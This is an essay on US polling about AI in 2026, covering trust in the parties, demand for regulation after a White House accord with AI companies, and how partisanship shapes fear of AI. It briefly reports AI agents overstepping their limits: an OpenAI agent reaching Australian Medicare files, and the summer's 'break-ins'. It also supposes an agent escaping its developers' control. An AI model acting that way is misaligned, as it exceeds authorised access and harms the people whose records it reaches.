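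Comparing different pollsters' results from before and after the accord can be misleading. Ipsos found in April that 51% trusted neither party to handle AI, and the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll found 49% in October, so distrust hardly changed by Ipsos's measure. AP-NORC found 39% in September, two weeks before the October poll and on the other side of the accord. Comparing only those two polls would suggest that distrust had jumped ten points. Part of the gap comes from people who trust both parties equally. Nearly two in ten chose that answer in AP-NORC's poll, compared with 11% in the Ipsos poll in April.

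### What changed between April and October

The April and October polls make a much better comparison because Ipsos ran both, using the same panel and asking about the same subject.

| Trusted more to handle AI | 24–28 April | 9–13 October |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 19% | 26% |
| Republicans | 18% | 19% |
| Both equally | 11% | about 6% |
| Neither | 51% | 49% |

(The "both equally" figure for October is what remains after subtracting the other answers from 100%, so it includes people who skipped the question.)

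Only half of the April sample answered this question. Even if only half answered it in October too, the margin of error on the Democrats' seven-point gain would be about three points, so the gain is probably real. Most of it seems to have come from "both equally" rather than from the Republicans, who had few supporters to lose on this issue.

This may be the clearest change in any of these polls, but it is a change in trust, and it took place over nearly six months. Those months included the summer's break-ins, the calls for a slowdown, all three of the president's steps and most of a midterm campaign. ABC News also reported that Trump's overall approval hit a record low in the October poll, so people may have moved towards Democrats on many subjects.

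No comparable pair exists for the other October questions. In April, Ipsos had asked people to rate Trump on a list of issues that did not include AI.

### Demand for regulation after the accord

Under the thermostatic model, fewer people should have wanted more regulation after the accord if they saw it as a real increase. In the October poll, about two-thirds still said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount.

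The same pollster has no earlier figure, but others had found similar majorities. In February and March, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. It published its results the day after the accord, so it must have conducted almost all of its interviews beforehand. These questions differ too much to show a trend. Still, two-thirds would be a surprisingly high figure for October if the accord had satisfied a large part of the public.

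Many people may never have heard of the accord, and those who had may not have counted a voluntary promise as regulation. Pollsters don't seem to have asked about either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a second sample its question in June and July, so repeating it this autumn would be a fairer test than any comparison now available. Any change in the answers could still reflect the summer's incidents as well as the accord.

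A University of Southern California survey taken after the accord and published on 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, found that most Americans wanted more regulation of AI and data centres. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of big technology companies crossed party lines. The survey doesn't settle whether the accord changed public fear of AI. By early November, neither AP-NORC nor ABC/Post/Ipsos appears to have published a second set of results for its autumn questions on AI.

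### Approval, trust and fear

The 67% disapproval figure may be weak evidence of what people think about AI. AP-NORC (2026) reports that Trump's overall disapproval in its polls was 67% in April and 62% in May, and that only 33% approved of him in July. His rating on AI looks similar to his overall rating. People do distinguish between issues to some extent, since in April his approval in the Ipsos poll ranged from 23% on the cost of living to 45% on the Mexican border. But someone who dislikes the president can easily answer "disapprove" without ever having thought about AI agents.

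Some of the 67% may also have been thinking about data centres and their effect on electricity bills. In the October poll, 66% opposed building new data centres in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. Trump has strongly supported them, and iDNES.cz reports that some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from his approach to AI, mainly because of data centres.

In October, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Even if everyone who saw a high risk also disapproved, at least 34% disapproved without seeing a high risk. This minimum is only approximate if different halves of the sample answered the two questions. These people may fear AI for other reasons, such as hacking, but we can't tell that from their disapproval.

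In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to increase their own power, although 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances. A Fox News poll found that registered voters had little confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. An accord between the government and AI companies is unlikely to reassure people who distrust both.

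In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 57% of respondents in April wanted the government to regulate AI significantly. When the same respondents were asked who should be primarily responsible for AI's safety, 43% chose the companies developing it, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. People can hold companies responsible for safety without wanting them to police themselves, just as most people would say that an airline is responsible for the safety of its planes and also want an inspector who can ground them.

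Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, one of the few surveys to ask directly about fear, included specific questions on AI for the first time in 2026. It found that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics and 49.7% of AI harming the economy, according to the Greek news report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (Gazzetta.gr). These fears ranked third and seventh in the survey. The interviews took place on 7–21 April, before the break-ins and the accord, so the results can't reflect either.

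Corrupt government officials were the most common fear in the Chapman survey, with 61.1% of respondents afraid or very afraid of them. The restored-control account assumes that people are comforted when the government takes charge, but an announcement of government action may do little to reassure someone who fears officials more than AI.

If Chapman repeats its AI questions in April 2027, the results will show whether reported fear rose or fell over the year, but not how much of the change was due to the accord.

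### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia would be a useful place to study the speed of a response because the dates are unusually clear. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September, and faced a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

The hearing came 110 days after the breach, but the Australian government wasn't told about the breach for the first 84 days. OpenAI found out in August, 44 to 74 days after the breach, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Australia therefore controlled only the last 26 days of the delay, and ministers or officials could have acted before the hearing.

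In the pandemic experiment, the state government knew about the outbreak throughout, so the small effect of speed it found applies, if at all, to the 26 days. A company's delay might affect people differently. Someone who learns that OpenAI took weeks to report a breach of medical insurance files may wonder what else it hasn't reported, which would be a risk signal about the company. They might also blame the government for not noticing the breach. These reactions would call for different remedies, such as a legal deadline for companies to report incidents in the first case and better monitoring of government systems in the second.

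A parliamentary hearing can show that somebody is holding the company to account, but it doesn't immediately make Medicare's files safer, and it produces another round of news stories about the breach. If Kasperson and colleagues are right, a hearing could increase alarm.

No Australian poll taken after the disclosure seems to have been published, so there is no evidence on which of these things happened. An ordinary pair of polls might not have settled it, because sampling error could hide an effect of speed as small as the one in the pandemic experiment. Interviews in July would have counted as "before" polls, because the breach had already happened but the public, the government and even OpenAI did not yet know about it.

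## How party identity changes the response

In 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI made them more concerned than excited, but by June 2026 Democrats were more likely to say so. Two groups can differ in how worried they are and still react to an event in the same way, so this reversal doesn't show that another AI incident would frighten Democrats more, or that a Republican president's promise would calm only Republicans. Polls by Pew Research Center (2026) suggest that the parties did react alike when AI first became big news. Nobody appears to have tested whether they would still do so after hearing what party leaders think.

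### Levels, effects and cues

Calling fear of AI partisan could mean three things. The parties could have different average levels of fear. An event could change fear more in one party than in the other, which is called party moderation. Or people could become more or less afraid when they learn where a party or its leader stands, which is called a party cue effect.

| Share who are afraid | Democrats | Republicans |
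|---|---|---|
| Before an incident | 60% | 40% |
| After it, if both parties react equally | 70% | 50% |
| After it, if Republicans react less | 70% | 42% |
| After an equal reaction, once a Republican president has called the danger a hoax | 73% | 44% |

If supporters of two parties differ by 20 points in their fear of AI before an incident, and both react to it equally, the gap will still be 20 points afterwards. A pollster who asked only afterwards would find that gap, and a newspaper might well report it as a partisan reaction to the incident.

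Polls before and after the incident would avoid that mistake, but they couldn't distinguish the last two rows. The gap grows to 28 or 29 points either because the incident itself affected Republicans less or because their president told them not to worry. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly choose who reads the president's remark.

Whether two parties reacted equally also depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a share of the people who were calm before. If 80% of one party and 20% of the other were already afraid, a ten-point rise in each would equal half of the calm people in the first party but only an eighth of those in the second.

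### Concern about AI has changed sides

The table shows the share of each party who told Pew that AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Each group includes independents who lean towards that party.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
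| Republican lead, in points | 14 | 14 | 13 | 9 | −1 | −7 |

The jump in concern about AI between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, is probably the best evidence on how party identity affects responses to AI. Concern rose by about the same amount in both parties, 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, even though Republicans had started out much more concerned. But people were reacting to the arrival of a technology, not to an accident or a government's response, and they did so before most politicians had said much about AI.

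Concern then fell by ten points among Republicans and rose by ten among Democrats. Pew Research Center found that most of this change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties did not change significantly. Some of the change could also come from people switching parties. If voters who liked AI became Republicans, Republican concern would fall without anyone becoming less worried.

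Other polls from autumn 2026 show similar gaps. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. These figures compare the parties' levels of concern rather than changes over time, so they don't show how either party reacted to the summer's incidents.

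Party differences also vary by subject. The Los Angeles Times reports that most people in both parties thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

### When the other party governs

Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, but Democrats have become the more concerned party since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. People may worry more about a powerful technology when the other party is in charge.

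The timing supports this for Democrats, whose concern did not change between 2023 and 2024 and then rose by five points in each of the next two years. It fits Republicans less well, because four points of their ten-point fall came before Trump's return. If Pew interviewed about 5,000 adults in both 2023 and 2024, as it did in 2025, each sample included perhaps 2,300 Republicans. The margin of error on the early fall would then be about three points, so the fall was probably real. The gap between the parties also narrowed over that year, but chance could explain this, because the margin rises to about four points when the Democrats' sampling error is included. The gap then moved by ten points between 2024 and 2025, far more than chance would usually produce.

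Trump's first term is a bigger problem for this explanation. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) cites a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in which Democrats supported AI development more than Republicans did. If people became wary of AI whenever the other party held the presidency, Democrats should have been the warier party then too. But people can support AI development and still worry about it. The explanation may also apply only when voters think of AI as the president's project, and few can have done so in 2019.

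The shift was largest among liberals and conservatives, but that doesn't do much to explain why it happened. People with strong political views would probably react most to a change of president, but they would also be the first to hear what their own leaders thought about AI.

Several other explanations are plausible:

- **Data centres.** Democrats are staunchly opposed to building AI data centres, and the parties differ significantly on the question, according to Echelon Insights' *Friday Findings*. But people can turn against data centres without changing their minds about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* describes a 12-point rise since March in opposition to a data centre in people's own area, while their expectations of how AI would affect the country hardly changed. Those figures cover the whole public, so opposite changes in the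 two parties could have cancelled out.
- **Jobs.** The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026. Axios (2026) reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their own careers and wages, and points out that younger voters, who worry about entry-level jobs, lean left. This could explain much of the Democrats' rise in concern. It can't explain the Republicans' fall, because their expectations about jobs barely changed (70% to 68%). Someone who has come to dislike AI for political reasons may also start to expect that it will destroy jobs.
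- **The industry's ties to Trump.** The parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 and have since moved apart, according to The Washington Times (2026). Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Republican leaders twice tried to stop states from regulating AI. Trump then told officials, including the AI investor David Sacks, to propose a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Axios suggests that Trump's support for AI may be reassuring some Republicans.

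The industry's ties to Trump fit the Pew figures best, since they could alarm Democrats and reassure Republicans. Pollsters could test this explanation by comparing views of different AI companies. If it is right, Democrats should have turned against Anthropic less than against the others, because Anthropic angered the administration in 2026 by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Nobody seems to have measured how much each explanation contributes, and all of them may be partly right.

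### Trust in the government's response

Party could change how people react to a government response because supporters of the president's party are more likely to trust it. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The pattern was reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted, so Democrats evidently weren't sceptical of regulators in general.

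Even a large gap in trust might lead to only a small difference in reactions. Suppose a new rule calmed only people who trusted the government, and only one in ten of them (another invented figure). Fear would fall by 5.4 points among Republicans and 3.6 among Democrats. That 1.8-point difference would be far too small for an ordinary poll to detect, and too small for the 2020 pandemic experiment as well.

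Party loyalty may also guide people less on AI than on other issues. The Los Angeles Times reports that only about half of the people in each party thought their own party was better able to handle AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither. Republicans who don't trust their own party on AI have little reason to feel safer when a Republican president acts on it.

### Party and fear during the pandemic

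No AI poll has tracked fear itself by party through a crisis, but researchers did this for COVID-19. *Politicization of a Pathogen* (Relihan, Holman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 6,514 Americans in March and April 2020, and 5,661 of them answered again six months later. Participants reported how often in the past week they had felt fear or worry about infection, death, shortages, unrest and the economy.

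Republicans were less afraid of AI than Democrats in the spring, and the gap had grown by the second survey. Each standard deviation toward the Republican end of the party scale was associated with 0.09 standard deviations less fear in the first survey and 0.17 in the second. If strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about three standard deviations apart on that scale, the gap in fear between them grew from roughly a quarter of a standard deviation to half. Average fear fell over the same period.

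Perceived risk did not always follow the same pattern. Republicans rated their chance of catching the virus lower than Democrats rated theirs, and that gap stayed about the same size, but the gap in how likely people thought they were to die if infected widened. The parties can therefore grow apart in fear without growing apart in how likely they think they are to catch the virus.

Republicans might worry less about illness in general, so Relihan and colleagues also asked about seasonal flu, which politicians weren't arguing over. In their abstract, they describe party as unrelated to the perceived risk of catching flu, but they report a small link in their results, of 0.04 standard deviations compared with 0.11 for catching COVID-19. A general difference in attitudes to illness could explain some of the COVID-19 gap, but probably not most of it.

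The researchers also compared Republicans who supported Trump with those who didn't. In the spring the two groups showed no clear difference in fear, but by the autumn Trump's supporters were about a quarter of a standard deviation less afraid. Trump had spent those months playing down the virus, so the gap looks like the effect of a party cue.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who weren't afraid of the virus may have been drawn to a president who agreed with them. The researchers stress that they measured party and past votes before the pandemic, but they asked about both again in the autumn. The number of people they counted as Republicans rose from 1,822 to 2,050 even though the survey lost more than 800 participants, which suggests they used the new answers for the second round. Some of the growing gap could therefore come from people changing their party identity.

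### When the danger comes closer

If party gaps come from people hearing different accounts of a distant threat, direct experience might close them. In *Morbid Polarization*, Rodriguez, Gadarian and colleagues (2022) tested this by interviewing a panel of Americans three times between March and June 2020, starting with 3,000 people. They compared people in states with many COVID-19 cases or deaths to people in states with few, and people whose family or friends had had the disease to people whose family and friends had not.

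The study measured support for policies, not fear. Democrats were more supportive of welfare measures such as free testing and paid sick leave, while Republicans were more supportive of national control measures such as border closures. The party gap over welfare measures widened between March and June, but exposure to the virus explained little of that change. People who had been ill, or knew someone who had, supported welfare measures more, and this pattern did not clearly differ between the parties.

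The results for other policies were less consistent. In states with more deaths, the parties disagreed more about national control in March, but this pattern later faded. In the worst-hit states, they also disagreed about extreme measures, such as delaying elections, in March but hardly at all by June. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that local conditions had at most a minor effect on policy preferences.

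Exposure wasn't random, and a state's death toll is a crude measure of what one resident saw. Still, the welfare results resemble the second row of the invented table, where both parties react by about the same amount and the gap between them remains. A serious AI accident might likewise increase support for regulation in both parties without narrowing the gap.

These studies are compatible with the pandemic experiment, in which changes to an imaginary outbreak affected fear similarly in both parties. The experiment compared how each party reacted to different scenarios, whereas Relihan and colleagues compared how afraid the parties were. Everyone in the experiment also read the same facts. During the real pandemic, a Republican might have heard from Trump that the virus would go away while a Democrat heard from her own leaders that it was getting worse. Such disagreement can make one party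 more afraid than the other even if both react to results in the same way.

The scenarios also gave no party cue, so the similar effects are evidence of how the two parties would react to an incident if they agreed on what had happened. That agreement may not last long after a real incident.

### Disliking the remedy

People sometimes play down a problem because they dislike the proposed solution, a tendency that Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named "solution aversion" in 2014. In one of their experiments, Republicans were more likely to accept a scientific statement about climate change when the proposed solution relied on the free market than when it relied on regulation.

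Something similar could happen with AI. A Republican who dislikes regulation might hear calls for a strict new law after an incident and decide that the danger can't be serious enough to need one. She would then be less afraid because she doubted the danger, not because she felt protected.

The pandemic experiment is an indirect test of solution aversion, because it varied the remedy and Republicans were less keen on strict measures than Democrats. If solution aversion were strong, a stay-at-home order should have lowered fear among Republicans relative to Democrats. Bechtel and colleagues found no such difference, though they could easily have missed a difference of three or four points. Their participants also could not easily play down a disease that the scenario described as deadly. And Republicans on average preferred stricter measures to weaker ones, so perhaps few of them disliked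 the remedy enough for the effect to appear.

An experiment on AI could randomly assign people to read that the government responded to an incident with either binding safety tests or a voluntary agreement, then ask them how dangerous AI agents are. Binding tests might make everyone think the danger was greater, as the risk-signal account predicts. If solution aversion occurs, estimates of the danger would rise less, or fall, among people who dislike regulation.

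### Party cues on AI

No published experiment appears to have attached a party or politician to an AI policy and then measured concern about AI. The closest result is in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, which reports that plans for new data centres draw less support when the question mentions Trump. This suggests that his name affects opinions on at least one AI-related issue, but people can oppose a data centre without being worried about AI. The fall in average support could also hide a rise among his supporters, just as his vaccine endorsement in 2020 moved Democrats and strong Republicans in opposite directions.

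Two related experiments don't measure concern about AI. Mitts and Raviv varied who delivered a message about AI and measured support for regulation. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment that asks people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity before answering questions about AI policy and dividing $100 among four organisations. It doesn't mention party, and with 600 to 800 participants it could reliably detect a difference between identity groups only of about half a standard deviation or more, which is large for a reaction to a short writing task.

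Battiston and colleagues had people read political statements that weren't attributed to any real party or leader, and the statements brought people closer together. Reading any of them reduced support for the more extreme petitions on AI. Statements that weren't purely pessimistic also made people about three points less willing to sign any petition. The researchers think parties may have made so little of AI partly because raising it doesn't seem to mobilise voters. Adding a Democrat's or Republican's name to the same statements might produce the opposite result, which would be easy to test.

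Many Americans may not yet know what their party thinks about AI, which would leave more room for party cues to shape their views. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* describes a survey in which 24% of people said Kamala Harris and Trump would have done about the same job of regulating AI, compared with 7% who said so about immigration. But the gap between the parties over who would have done better was still 65 points on AI, compared with 75 on immigration, so the article goes too far in concluding that neither side has claimed the issue.

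### How AI becomes a partisan issue

American state legislators were already splitting along party lines over some AI bills in 2021, when Republicans among the public were still more concerned about AI than Democrats. Jacobson and colleagues studied AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022 to find out why only some split the parties. They suggest that the likelihood of a split depends on how a bill's supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for the bill, and which existing policy area it falls under.

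An Idaho Republican proposed a law on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. The sponsor then emphasised that nobody could see how the software worked. The bill passed with support from both parties after legislators dropped the bias requirement but kept the transparency requirement.

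Republican support fell from one AI measure to the next in Illinois and rose in Colorado. In 2019, both parties in Illinois backed a law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Insurers and business groups opposed it, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. A law restricting facial recognition won more Republican support the following year, after six academics had given evidence in favour of it.

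Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

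These findings concern politicians' votes and opinions, not the public's fear, but they suggest how a party gap in fear might arise. An AI agent that escapes its developers' control is a new kind of problem with no obvious connection to old disputes between the parties, so news of it might alarm Democrats and Republicans about equally. News that an AI system had interfered with an election or discriminated by race would probably divide them at once, because the parties already disagree about those issues.

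The government's response could also divide people who had agreed about the incident. Judging by the state laws, a binding rule should split the parties more than a duty to disclose information, and a voluntary agreement might split them least. The White House accord was voluntary, but Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, so Democrats could have objected to his signing it even if they accepted the text.
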